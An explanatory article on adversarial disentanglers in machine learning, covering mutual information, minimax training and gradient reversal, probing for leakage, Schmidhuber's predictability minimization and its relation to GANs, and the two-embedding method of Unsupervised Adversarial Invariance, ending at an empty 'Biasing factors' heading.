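# Adversarial disentanglers: separating latent factors by making each embedding unpredictable from the other

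## What does it mean to separate latent factors, and what can prediction tell us about it?

An adversarial disentangler is a neural network that learns to predict one part of a representation from another, while the network that produces both parts learns to make that prediction fail. Researchers use it to divide the information a network extracts from its input into two vectors (lists of numbers), one for the task and one for everything else. The technique belongs to disentangled representation learning, a field that aims to represent the separate causes behind a piece of data in separate parts of a network's internal description of it. Its vocabulary comes partly from that field and partly from information theory.

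### Identity and lighting

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the Extended Yale B collection with photographs of 38 people, lit from the front or from one of four corners. Suppose a program must name the person in each photograph. The photograph is the input x, and the person's identity is the target y. A neural network, which is a function with many weights that are tuned on examples during training, turns the pixels into a much shorter vector. A second, smaller network works out the name from that vector. The first network is the encoder, and its output is an embedding, or representation, of the photograph.

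Identity and lighting are both latent factors, underlying properties that vary across the data and together shape the pixels, although no single pixel records either of them. Lighting is also a nuisance factor here because it is irrelevant to the target, but identity would be the nuisance if the task were to estimate the lamp's position. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as any random variable that affects the input but carries no information about the target. They prove that, for a target with discrete values, the input can always be written as x = f(y, n), where n is some nuisance independent of y. So in theory, the input in any classification task can be separated into the target and an independent nuisance. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find this separation, and n need not be anything as recognisable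 as lighting.

Lighting is a troublesome nuisance factor because it changes a photograph so much. *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) cites an earlier finding that lighting and viewing direction almost always alter the image of a face more than a change of person does. A method that keeps the largest variations in the pixels therefore keeps the lighting. Training on identity labels alone is not enough to remove other factors either. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) examined face-recognition networks trained only with identity labels and found that hair colour and even image contrast still influenced the layout of the embeddings. Hair colour may help to tell people apart, so its influence is not in itself a fault, but that is harder to argue for contrast.

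Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, argue for keeping the nuisance in a vector of its own rather than deleting it, since what is useless for one task may matter for a closely related one, and a system that generates new data needs all the factors. Their example is speech synthesis, where one may want to put one person's words into another person's voice. *TraceDiffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues, 2026) separates factors in faces, training one encoder for identity and another for attributes such as hair colour and age. Its image generator then steers away from a real person's identity while keeping the attributes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 96.9% of the images reconstructed without steering matched the source person, compared with 1.3% of the steered images. The steering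 depends on the separation, because if the identity vector also held attributes, moving away from the person would change the attributes too.

*Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a single encoder that produces two embeddings, e1 and e2. The task embedding e1 should hold what the target requires, and the nuisance embedding e2 should hold the rest. To keep them separate without any labels for the lighting, two disentanglers are trained to predict each embedding from the other, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

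### Independence and mutual information

One exact meaning of "separate" is statistically independent. Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Equivalently, the probability of any pair of values is the product of their individual probabilities. For example, the usual training set from Extended Yale B has 38 × 5 = 190 photographs, one for each combination of person and lighting group. If we draw one at random, the chance of a given person is 1/38, the chance of a given lighting group, such as frontal light, is 1/5, and the chance of that person in that light is 1/190, which is the product. Identity and lighting are therefore independent in this set.

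Real collections are seldom so tidy. Take 100 photographs of two people, Ana and Ben, with the lamp on the left or on the right:

| | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 40 |

Each person appears in half of the photographs, and so does each lamp position. If person and lamp position were independent, every cell would contain 25 photographs. Here, learning that a photograph shows Ana raises the chance that the lamp is on the left from 50% to 80%.

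Mutual information measures how far a pair of variables is from independence. For variables A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The table gives 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits (0.19 nats, if one uses natural logarithms). There is another way to arrive at the same figure. Before anyone looks at the face, the uncertainty about the lamp, which information theory calls entropy and writes H, is one bit. Once the person is known, 0.72 bits remain, and the difference is the mutual information. It would reach a full bit if Ana always had the lamp on her left and Ben always on his right. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

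The goal for the two embeddings is then I(e1; e2) = 0. We can't draw up such a table for two vectors with dozens of continuous coordinates each, because almost every cell would be empty, so adversarial disentanglers use prediction instead.

### What a failed prediction shows

Let a network g guess e2 from e1, and score it by the average squared distance between the guess and the truth. Write m for the mean of e2. If e1 and e2 are independent, the expected score splits into two parts:

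E‖e2 − g(e1)‖² = E‖e2 − m‖² + E‖g(e1) − m‖².

The first part is the spread of e2 around its mean, which g does not affect. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only if g always outputs m. So no network, however large, can do better than a constant guess. The same holds for categories, where the best constant guess is the list of overall frequencies. In the balanced Yale set, knowing who the person is does not raise the accuracy of predicting the lighting group above one in five.

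If a network reliably beats the constant guess on new data, its input and target are therefore dependent. Failure to beat that guess does not prove independence, because the network may be too simple or badly trained, or the error measure may not detect the kind of dependence present. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example in which a simple classifier is misleading. It reports tests on CelebA face embeddings from four encoders after treatment with LEACE, a procedure that removes the information linear classifiers can use to predict an attribute. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new data, which on its own would suggest that the attribute was almost gone, but a non-linear network scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the same vectors.

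### Adversaries, minimax training and gradient reversal

Adversarial methods turn the failed prediction into a training goal. An adversary is any network that trains alongside the encoder to find information which the encoder should remove. It is easiest to follow when labels for the nuisance exist, as in the lighting experiment of Xie and colleagues, where the adversary guesses the lighting group from the embedding and a separate predictor guesses the person. One round of training goes roughly like this:

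1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into embeddings.
2. The predictor guesses each person and the adversary guesses each lighting group. A loss, a number that grows with the errors, scores each of them.
3. The predictor and the adversary each adjust their weights to reduce their own loss.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the predictor's loss and to increase the adversary's.

The name for this is minimax training, since one set of networks minimises an objective that another set maximises. With λ as a weight that sets how much the removal of lighting counts, the objective is

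min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L_predictor − λ L_adversary.

The minus sign makes the adversary's maximisation the same thing as reducing its own loss.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this game to work. Xie and colleagues show that, for a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true probability of each lighting group given the embedding. Against such an adversary, the encoder tries to maximise the remaining uncertainty about the lighting, H(lighting | embedding), while keeping the person predictable. The data fix the total uncertainty about the lighting, so this is the same as minimising the mutual information between lighting and embedding. The argument assumes networks of unlimited capacity and an adversary that is optimal for the current encoder. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the second is more delicate because the encoder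 changes at every training step.

Most implementations use gradient reversal to carry out steps 3 and 4 together. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for a related problem. Its adversary predicted which of two data sources an example came from, so that a classifier with labels from one source would also work on the other. A gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if a given number increased slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient reversal adds a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes the embedding forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

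If raising one coordinate of the embedding would increase the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3, ordinary training would lead the encoder to lower that coordinate, which helps the adversary. With gradient reversal, the encoder receives −0.3 (times λ) and raises the coordinate instead. The adversary still gets the ordinary gradient, so a single backward pass trains the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it. The two networks can also be trained alternately, with one frozen while the other learns. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that alternating gives more control over the balance between the two, but they chose reversal because an earlier report had found it easier to optimise.

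Researchers still use gradient reversal in face recognition. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applied it to attributes that ought not to matter for identity. Suppressing accessories such as hats and earrings raised average verification accuracy (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) very slightly, from 84.66% to 84.74%. Suppressing hair attributes lowered it to 84.04%. Verification from hair attributes alone, without images, was about 80% accurate, probably because people in these collections rarely change their hair between photographs. Hair therefore did not meet the strict definition of a nuisance factor in this data.

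### Leakage and probes

After training, the adversary's own score is an unreliable measure of whether the embedding still contains information about the lighting. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) say that an attribute has leaked if a classifier can be trained to predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy. By this definition, an embedding can leak information about the lighting even if the training adversary failed to find it.

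The test for separation is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a model, using it to generate representations, and then training a separate classifier to predict some property from them. The encoder is frozen by then, so the probe's gradients never reach it.

A probe can do better than the adversary even when the two have the same architecture. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, in data where a blind guess is right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the encoder appeared to have succeeded completely. But a new network of the same design, trained on the finished embeddings of the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The test set held about 10,000 tweets, so a six-point lead over chance is too large to be sampling noise.

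Training determines which of the functions allowed by its architecture a network computes. An adversary learns from embeddings that keep changing in ways that make its current weights predict worse. Its low score means that those particular weights no longer work on the current embeddings. The probe is trained from scratch on fixed embeddings, which don't change in response to what it learns.

Like other prediction tests, probes can show that information is present but not that it is absent. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property. Because a probe can miss information, the estimate is best read as a lower bound. For a balanced two-way attribute, an accuracy of 56% guarantees at least 1 − H(0.56), or about 0.01 bits out of a possible one. This bound is small, but a stronger probe could only raise it.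 If a probe performs at chance, a different probe might still recover information.

Simple classifiers can still find information that the adversary misses. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions tracked the unwanted attributes less and less during training, but a logistic regression afterwards recovered a considerable amount of the signal. Dombrowski and colleagues test their encoders with separately trained classifiers, and train the image generator only once the encoders pass.

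## Where did the idea of mutually unpredictable codes come from?

The idea of training a network's outputs to be unpredictable from one another dates from the early 1990s. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, developed it for learning without labels or any division into task and nuisance. The encoder produced a handful of numbers, called code units here. Each unit had its own predictor, a small network that took all the other units as input and predicted that unit's value. The predictors learned to predict accurately, while the encoder learned to give each unit values that its predictor would get wrong.

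### Factorial codes

The aim was a factorial code, in which the units are statistically independent, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison had described this goal in 1989 but had no efficient general method for reaching it. Schmidhuber suspected the general problem might be NP-hard, which would mean no fast method could always solve it.

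One of Schmidhuber's examples has four input patterns with unequal probabilities. Here are two ways to encode them with two binary units:

| Pattern | Probability | Code F | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 2/9 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 2/9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| d | 4/9 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In code F, the first unit is 1 for patterns a and c, and the second is 1 for a and b, each with probability 1/3. Both are 1 only for pattern a, which has probability 1/9, the product of the two. The probabilities of the other three patterns are also products of their unit probabilities, so code F is factorial. Code B also gives every pattern its own code word, but its units are dependent. Its first unit is 1 two-thirds of the time, but four-fifths of the time when the second unit is 1. This dependence is weak, with a mutual information of about 0.07 bits.

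Schmidhuber expected several benefits from such codes. If several objects in a picture move independently, neighbouring pixels of one object vary together, and a factorial code would have to represent each object's position separately. If two units of the code became dependent, that would also reveal a new association.

A binary factorial code must meet three criteria. Each unit must be either 0 or 1 (the binary criterion), the input must be recoverable from the code (invertibility), and no unit may depend on the others (independence). Without invertibility, the problem would be trivial, because units that never change are independent of everything.

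### How the units and predictors compete

Write y_i for the value of unit i, between 0 and 1, and P_i for its predictor's guess. Each predictor learns to minimise its squared error over all input patterns p:

E_i = ½ Σ_p (P_i − y_i)².

The best guess is the conditional mean, the average of y_i given the values of the other units. For a binary unit, this is the probability that the unit is 1 given those values.

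Schmidhuber first gave each criterion its own term. V is half the summed squared distance of the units from their means, and it is largest when the units are binary and each equals 0 and 1 equally often. I is the error of an extra network that reconstructs the input from the code. H is half the summed squared distance between the predictors' outputs and the units' means, and it is zero for independent binary units. The encoder would then maximise a weighted sum, αV − βI − γH. The weights are hard to choose because the terms can conflict. In code F, each unit is 1 only a third of the time, so V is below its maximum even though this is the desired code.

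The version that Schmidhuber preferred has a single term:

V_C = ½ Σ_i Σ_p (P_i − y_i)².

V_C is the sum of the predictors' errors, which the predictors minimise and the encoder maximises. A unit that is constant or copies another unit adds nothing to V_C, because its predictor can learn to predict it exactly. To raise V_C, a unit has to vary in a way that can't be predicted from the other units. The encoder also can't inflate the error just by making its outputs larger, because they stay between 0 and 1.

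When the predictors are perfect, V_C equals V − H, so it both rewards variation and penalises predictability. The four patterns show how close the balance between the two can be. Suppose the training set contains pattern a once, b and c twice each, and d four times. In code F, neither unit helps predict the other, so each predictor always outputs 1/3. Its squared errors add up to 9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2, and V_C is half the sum over both units, which is also 2. In code B, the errors add up to 1.8 for the first unit and 2 for the second, so V_C = 1.9.

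The difference is only 5%. Code B loses 0.21 through predictability but regains half of that because its second unit is 1 with probability 5/9, which is closer to 1/2 than 1/3 is. Schmidhuber took this as a sign that some local maxima of the objective, where gradient training can get stuck, may score almost as well as the best code.

Schmidhuber conjectured that if a set of patterns has a factorial code whose units are each binary or constant, then a code of that kind maximises V_C, even when real-valued codes are allowed. Apart from code F and its versions with the units swapped or the 0s and 1s exchanged, no assignment of two binary units to the four patterns scores above 1.9. The 1992 paper gave justifications for special cases but no general proof. Schmidhuber's later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019), refers to a proof from 1992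 that is limited to binary factorial codes.

Training alternates between two passes:

1. The encoder stays fixed while the predictors reduce their errors over several rounds of the training set. Schmidhuber used five.
2. The predictors stay fixed while the encoder changes its weights to increase V_C. The gradient runs backwards through the predictors to their inputs, which are the code units, and from there into the encoder.

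An on-line version updated the encoder and the predictors at the same time, after every pattern. Because they shared one objective, the only change needed was to flip the sign of the encoder's gradient. This is essentially the gradient reversal that Ganin and colleagues used more than twenty years later.

### The experiments of 1992

Schmidhuber tested the method on very small problems, using V_C alone, with ten runs for each set-up. In some set-ups each pattern switched on its own input line, while in the others the patterns were strings of bits. The table lists how many runs ended with a factorial code.

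| Input | Patterns | Code units | Updates | Runs with a factorial code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line per pattern | 4 | 2 | Alternating | 8 of 10 |
| One line per pattern | 4 | 3 | Alternating | 7 of 10 |
| One line per pattern | 4 | 4 | Alternating | 5 of 10 |
| One line per pattern | 16 | 4 | Alternating | 1 of 10 |
| Bits | 4 | 2 | Simultaneous | 10 of 10 |
| Bits | 4 | 4 | Simultaneous | 10 of 10 |
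| Bits | 16 | 4 | Simultaneous | 9 of 10 |
| Bits, unequal probabilities | 4 | 2 | Alternating | 7 of 10 |
| Bits, unequal probabilities | 4 | 3 | Alternating | 9 of 10 |

We can't conclude from this that simultaneous updates work better, because in every set-up with bits, the input bits were already independent and the encoder could succeed by copying them. When each pattern had its own input line, the encoder had to construct the bits itself. When Schmidhuber presented the four unequal patterns this way, with two units, fewer than half of the runs succeeded.

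The worst result, 1 success in 10 runs, is partly due to strict scoring. With 16 patterns and four binary units, every pattern needs its own code word, so a run fails if any two patterns share one. Of the nine failed runs, four produced 15 different code words, three produced 13 and two produced 12. Still, the success rate fell from 8 of 10 with two units to 1 of 10 with only four.

The set-ups with more units than necessary tested whether the code would use only as many as it needed. Two binary units are enough for four patterns, and in the successful runs the surplus units settled on constant values. When these runs failed, the code was usually still invertible but spread over too many units. In three of the ten two-unit runs with unequal probabilities, different patterns ended up with the same code, so information about the input was lost. V_C has no reconstruction term to prevent that.

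A modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *predictability-min-binary-factors*, does include one. It mixes four independent binary factors into eight numbers and trains an encoder to recover them. All eight runs, each with a different random start, succeeded completely. In the run reported in detail, the average mutual information between pairs of units fell from about 0.15 nats to about 0.0001, and the predictors' mean squared error rose to 0.25, the same as always guessing one half. But the program also uses a newer optimiser and takes three predictor steps for every encoder step. Its mixing is linear, which makes the task easy for older statistical methods too. So we can't infer from these results whether the 1992 procedure was more reliable than the original counts suggest.

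Schmidhuber left open whether the method would be useful on real data. Four years later, *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors* (Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin, 1996) applied a simplified version to real images. The units became detectors for edges at particular orientations and for dark spots on brighter surroundings, features that people already considered useful for processing and compressing images.

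### Troubles that the first paper foresaw

Schmidhuber warned in 1992 that a linear predictor can miss a dependence completely. Suppose two units are independent fair bits and a third is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 exactly when they differ. The four equally likely codes are then 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two units are independent, but together they determine the third. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Neither input is correlated with the unit being predicted, so the best linear predictor gives both inputs zero weight and always outputs one half.

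Schmidhuber concluded that the encoder would then gain nothing by removing the redundancy. It would in fact score higher by creating it. With linear predictors, all three units seem unpredictable and V_C is 1.5, while a factorial code for the same four patterns, with two fair bits and one constant unit, scores only 1. With predictors that can represent XOR, the redundant code drops to 0 and the factorial code still scores 1. In Schmidhuber's experiments, predictors with a hidden layer, which can learn such relations, gave better results.

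More powerful predictors have not always helped since then. In *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) revived predictability minimization for learning image features without labels. Their encoder learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features, while a predictor is trained to predict randomly hidden features from the visible ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a simple classifier using these features was 70.5% accurate when they calculated the best linear predictor directly and 67.7% when they trained a one-layer predictor step by step. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with a three-layer predictor, which was still above the 34.1% they got without any penalty on redundancy.

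Zollikofer and colleagues found no evidence that removing complex redundancy improves the features. However, when they measured the remaining redundancy on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with only 10 classes, the deeper predictors had also removed less than the one-layer predictor. So the fall in accuracy may have more to do with the difficulty of training against a deep predictor than with the value of independent features.

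Schmidhuber also anticipated instability. When the encoder and the predictors change at the same time, each follows the gradient of a function that the other is changing. He wrote that only experiments could show how much of this a given implementation would tolerate. The small on-line experiments ran without major problems, with learning rates ten times higher for the predictors than for the encoder.

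The last of these warnings concerns real-valued codes. A binary unit's mean determines its whole distribution, so the unit is independent of the others if they don't change its conditional mean. The other units can change the spread of a real-valued unit without changing its mean, so Schmidhuber noted that a constant conditional mean doesn't prove independence. To address this, De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, have the predictors guess a learned transformation of each unit instead of its raw value. They prove that the best solution then has fully independent units, provided that the networks have unlimited capacity. The embeddings in an adversarial disentangler are usually real-valued, so the warning applies to them too.

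### Predictability minimization and generative adversarial networks

Most people know adversarial training from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN has a generator that turns random numbers into artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator that estimates whether an example is real or artificial. The generator learns to produce data that the discriminator misclassifies.

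Before *Generative Adversarial Nets* was published, an anonymous NIPS reviewer asked whether the method should perhaps be called "inverse PM", short for predictability minimization. Predictability minimization learns to turn data with a complicated distribution into independent outputs, and a GAN does the reverse, turning independent random inputs into data with a complicated distribution. The GAN team replied that the competition in the older method was more qualitative than formal, because each network had its own objective, while a GAN's networks play a minimax game over a single function.

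The published version of "Generative Adversarial Nets" called predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work but listed three differences. It described the older method as only a regulariser, an extra term that encourages independence while a network learns some other task. It also said that the older method compares single numbers, whereas a generator passes a whole vector to its opponent, and that predictability minimization was an ordinary optimisation problem, not a minimax game.

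Schmidhuber's review corrects the claim about minimax. Schmidhuber has a stake in who was first, but the 1992 paper supports the correction. It states that the units maximise the same function that the predictors minimise, and all its reported experiments worked that way. Those experiments involved no other task, so calling the method a mere regulariser doesn't fit them. The GAN team's account is closer to the versions with separate terms for variation, reconstruction and independence, in which the encoder's objective does differ from the predictors'. Each predictor does output a single number, but its input is the vector of all the other units.

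The review also presents GANs as a special case of another of Schmidhuber's ideas, artificial curiosity, from 1990. In artificial curiosity, one network generates outputs and a second predicts their effects, and each minimises what the other maximises. Adversarial disentanglers have more in common with predictability minimization than with GANs or artificial curiosity, because both start from data and try to make the parts of a code independent.

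## How do two disentanglers split a representation in two?

Predictability minimization gives every code unit its own predictor and treats all the units alike. Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance (Jaiswal et al., 2018) uses only two predictors, one for the task embedding e1 and one for the nuisance embedding e2. Making e1 and e2 unpredictable from each other doesn't determine which factors each one holds, since swapping their contents would leave them just as independent. The method therefore also trains the encoder on prediction and reconstruction, which together determine where the factors go.

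### The modules

"Unsupervised" refers to the nuisance factors only, since the method does need labels for the target, such as the names of the people in the Yale photographs. It has these parts:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Photograph x | e1 and e2 |
| Predictor | e1 | Guess at the person, y |
| Dropout | e1 | Noisy copy of e1 |
| Decoder | Noisy copy of e1, and e2 | Reconstruction of x |
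| Dis1 | e1 | Guess at e2 |
| Dis2 | e2 | Guess at e1 |

Dropout sets each coordinate of e1 to zero with a fixed probability, making a new random selection each time. Only the decoder receives this noisy copy, while the predictor and Dis1 receive the original e1. After training, the encoder and predictor are enough to identify the person, so running the network takes no more computation than running an ordinary classifier.

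For the Yale photographs, every trained module was a single layer. In *RoPAD*, Jaiswal, Xia and colleagues (2019) started from a deeper image network for telling real faces from printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. They cut the network after the layer that produces a 64-number embedding and added a second layer of the same design alongside that layer. The original layer outputs e1, the new one outputs e2, and they share all the earlier layers.

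*NIESR* (Hsu, Jaiswal and Natarajan, 2019) uses two separate encoders for speech recognition, each of which turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. Each disentangler uses one whole sequence to predict each vector in the other, because the vector at the same moment may not be enough. The encoders mix information from across the recording, so a trace of the speaker's voice at one moment may turn up in e1 at another.

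### Why prediction and reconstruction compete

Training the predictor pushes information that helps identify the person into e1. Training the decoder pushes all information about the photograph into e2, because dropout damages the decoder's copy of e1 but leaves e2 reliable.

If we remove the dropout, the competition disappears. The encoder can put the whole photograph into e1 and output the same e2 for every input. e1 then contains everything the predictor and decoder need, so the decoder can ignore e2. Because a constant is independent of everything, even an exact penalty on the dependence between e1 and e2 would be zero. This solution satisfies every requirement, but e1 still contains as much information about the lighting as the photograph did.

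Dropout on e1 gives the encoder a reason to store the lighting in e2. Suppose the lighting is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, stored in one coordinate of e1. Dropout erases that coordinate with probability p, and the decoder can then do no better than guess the mean, so its average squared error for the lighting is p. If the encoder moves the number to e2, the error falls to zero.

The encoder can also lower the error by storing copies, though. If k coordinates of e1 each hold the lighting, the decoder loses it only when dropout erases all of them, so the error is p^k. Hsu and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.4, at which five copies reduce the error to 0.01. *Robust speaker recognition using unsupervised adversarial invariance* (Peri, Pal and colleagues, 2019) used a rate of 0.75, at which five copies still leave an error of 0.24. But its e1 had 128 coordinates and its e2 only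 32, so e1, which was supposed to describe only the speaker, had more room for copies. Dropout makes e1 less reliable for storing nuisance factors, by an amount that depends on the dropout rate and the width of e1. One NIPS reviewer of Jaiswal and colleagues' paper asked for more justification of dropout as the source of noise, and another asked for tests with different amounts of it.

Even with dropout, prediction and reconstruction alone don't separate the factors. Both embeddings could contain the whole photograph, and the predictor and decoder would still work well. The disentanglers penalize this duplication, because it lets them predict each embedding from the other.

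### The objective and its sign

The general form of the method combines three losses:

L = α L_pred + β L_dec + γ L_dis.

L_pred grows with the predictor's errors and L_dec with the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. L_dis can be any penalty on dependence between e1 and e2, and α, β and γ set how much each loss counts. In the adversarial version, the disentanglers' squared errors take the place of L_dis:

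D = ‖e2 − Dis1(e1)‖² + ‖e1 − Dis2(e2)‖².

The published formula is easy to misread. It adds γ times the disentanglement losses to the other two terms, and has the encoder, predictor and decoder minimise the total while the disentanglers maximise it. Since Jaiswal and colleagues say that these losses are mean squared errors, the formula taken literally describes the wrong game. The disentanglers would learn to guess as badly as possible, and the encoder would make the embeddings easier to predict. Peri and colleagues print the same combination of a squared error and a maximum. Hsu and colleagues put the intention into words: the disentanglers minimise their squared error, and the encoders should produce embeddings that do not predict each other. With the sign written out, the objective is

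min over encoder, predictor and decoder, max over Dis1 and Dis2, of α L_pred + β L_dec − γ D.

This is the same game as with Xie and colleagues' lighting adversary, except that the adversaries now try to predict vectors that the encoder itself produces.

Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, an extension of the 2018 method, explain that the encoder doesn't actually maximise D. While the encoder trains, they compare the disentanglers' guesses with random vectors r1 and r2, and the encoder lowers

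‖r2 − Dis1(e1)‖² + ‖r1 − Dis2(e2)‖².

They draw every coordinate of r1 and r2 uniformly from −1 to 1, the same range to which the encoder's last layer confines e1 and e2. Their reasoning is that if the embeddings were independent, a disentangler could do no better than predict random noise, so the encoder should change until noise is the best that the disentanglers can manage. (Under squared error the best guess would really be the mean, and averaged over many random targets, this loss does pull the guesses towards a constant, zero.)

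Random targets also explain the plus sign. The disentanglers and the encoder both minimise a squared error, but the disentanglers train against the true embeddings and the encoder against random vectors. Hsu and colleagues use the same scheme and correctly write their loss as a plain sum. The 2018 paper does not mention random targets, but its experiments probably used them, because the extension reprints its results for the Yale photographs and several other datasets.

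### The training loop

Training alternates between the disentanglers and the rest of the network. With the settings from 2018 and the random targets from 2019, it runs as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder, the predictor and the decoder. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into e1 and e2.
2. Dis1 guesses e2 from e1, and Dis2 guesses e1 from e2. Both adjust their weights to reduce their squared error against the true embeddings.
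3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the disentanglers have made five updates.
4. Freeze the disentanglers. The encoder produces e1 and e2 for a batch, the predictor guesses y from e1, and the decoder reconstructs x from e2 and the noisy copy of e1.
5. The disentanglers guess again, this time for comparison with newly drawn random vectors.
6. Add 100 times the prediction loss, 0.1 times the reconstruction loss and 1 times the disentanglers' loss against the random vectors. The encoder, the predictor and the decoder adjust their weights to reduce the sum.
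7. Return to step 1.

As in predictability minimization, the encoder's gradient comes through the frozen adversaries, so the quality of its direction depends on how well they are trained. Jaiswal and colleagues would ideally train the disentanglers to convergence before every encoder update, but that would take too long. Five disentangler updates per encoder update worked well enough in their experiments, though they note that harder problems may need more.

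Later users of the method changed most of these numbers:

| Work | Data | α | β | γ | Dropout rate | Disentangler updates per encoder update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues, 2018 | All datasets | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | Not stated | 5 |
| Hsu and colleagues | WSJ0, read newspaper text | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Hsu and colleagues | CHiME3, noisy speech | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
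| Hsu and colleagues | TIMIT, sentences in eight dialects | 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Peri and colleagues | VoxCeleb, celebrity interviews | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 10 |

The weights multiply losses with different scales, so a β of 50 on one dataset does not mean that reconstruction mattered 500 times more than on another with a β of 0.1. Still, Hsu and colleagues needed different weights for each of three speech collections, so it is doubtful that 100, 0.1 and 1 would work in general. Hsu and colleagues chose their weights by performance on development data, while Peri and colleagues checked whether the losses converged on part of the training data.

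### How the weights divide the factors

Jaiswal and colleagues analyse the ratio α/β by assuming that the disentanglers separate the factors perfectly, so each factor is in only one embedding. If the ratio grows without limit, reconstruction no longer matters and the network becomes an ordinary classifier. Then e1 must contain identity, but nothing removes lighting from it. If the ratio shrinks to zero, prediction no longer matters and the network becomes an autoencoder, which only learns to reproduce its input. Every factor then ends up in e2.

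A simplified cost comparison shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose that taking a factor out of e1 would raise the prediction loss by a, and that reading it through dropout instead of from e2 would raise the reconstruction loss by b. Keeping the factor in e1 costs βb, and moving it to e2 costs αa. So e1 is the cheaper place when

α/β > b/a.

For a nuisance factor such as lighting, a is zero, so placing it in e2 gives a lower loss however small β is. Identity has a positive a, so it stays in e1 until β becomes too large. At the 2018 settings the ratio is 1,000, so a factor leaves e1 only if b is more than a thousand times a. As β rises, the first useful factors to leave are those that matter little to the target but a lot to the picture. Real factors don't have separate losses that add up, but the comparison gives the same order of events as the paper's analysis.

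In the extension, Jaiswal and colleagues tested this on the Yale photographs and on rotated handwritten digits, holding α at 100 and γ at 1 while raising β from 0.000001 to 1. Accuracy at predicting the target rose at first, as nuisance factors left e1, and fell once reconstruction began to take away information that the predictor needed. In the loss comparison, even the smallest β would be enough to move the lighting out of e1. Accuracy still improved at first as β grew, probably because training was finite and a tiny weight produces a tiny gradient. Jaiswal and colleagues did not report a similar test for the amount of dropout.

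They therefore advise starting with β far below α and increasing it for as long as the prediction improves. Any γ that separates the embeddings should work, though one would need a probe to check that they are separate.

### The win-win equilibrium

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that prediction and disentanglement can both be optimal at once, which they call a win-win equilibrium. This happens when e1 contains exactly the factors that inform the target and e2 contains exactly the rest. The predictor then has all the information it needs, and neither embedding helps to predict the other. Xie and colleagues had already drawn the same distinction for adversaries with labels, where the outcome is win-win if the unwanted attribute is independent of the target and a compromise if it isn't.

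The argument depends on the assumptions that the networks have unlimited capacity, which Xie and colleagues also assumed, and that the target is independent of the nuisance factors.

Independence from the target turns out to be a weaker condition than it looks. Imagine a task of deciding whether someone is over 40, with equal numbers of photographs of four people:

| | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right |
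|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | Ana | Ben |
| Under 40 | Carla | Dev |

The lamp's position is independent of the target, since the lamp is on the left for half of each age group. But an encoder that judges age by recognising the person would put identity into e1, and the lamp's position can be inferred from identity. If e2 recorded that position, Dis1 could then predict it from e1 without error. A win-win solution still exists, in which e1 contains only the age group and e2 only the lamp's position, and the two together determine who is in the photograph. No clean split exists if we treat identity as a single factor that must go to one side or the other, as the division into informative and uninformative factors suggests.

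The equilibrium argument shows that a good solution exists and that the two aims don't conflict at that point, but not that training will reach it. Whether alternating gradient updates find it, with five disentangler updates at a time and networks of one or two layers, is an empirical question.

### Biasing factors

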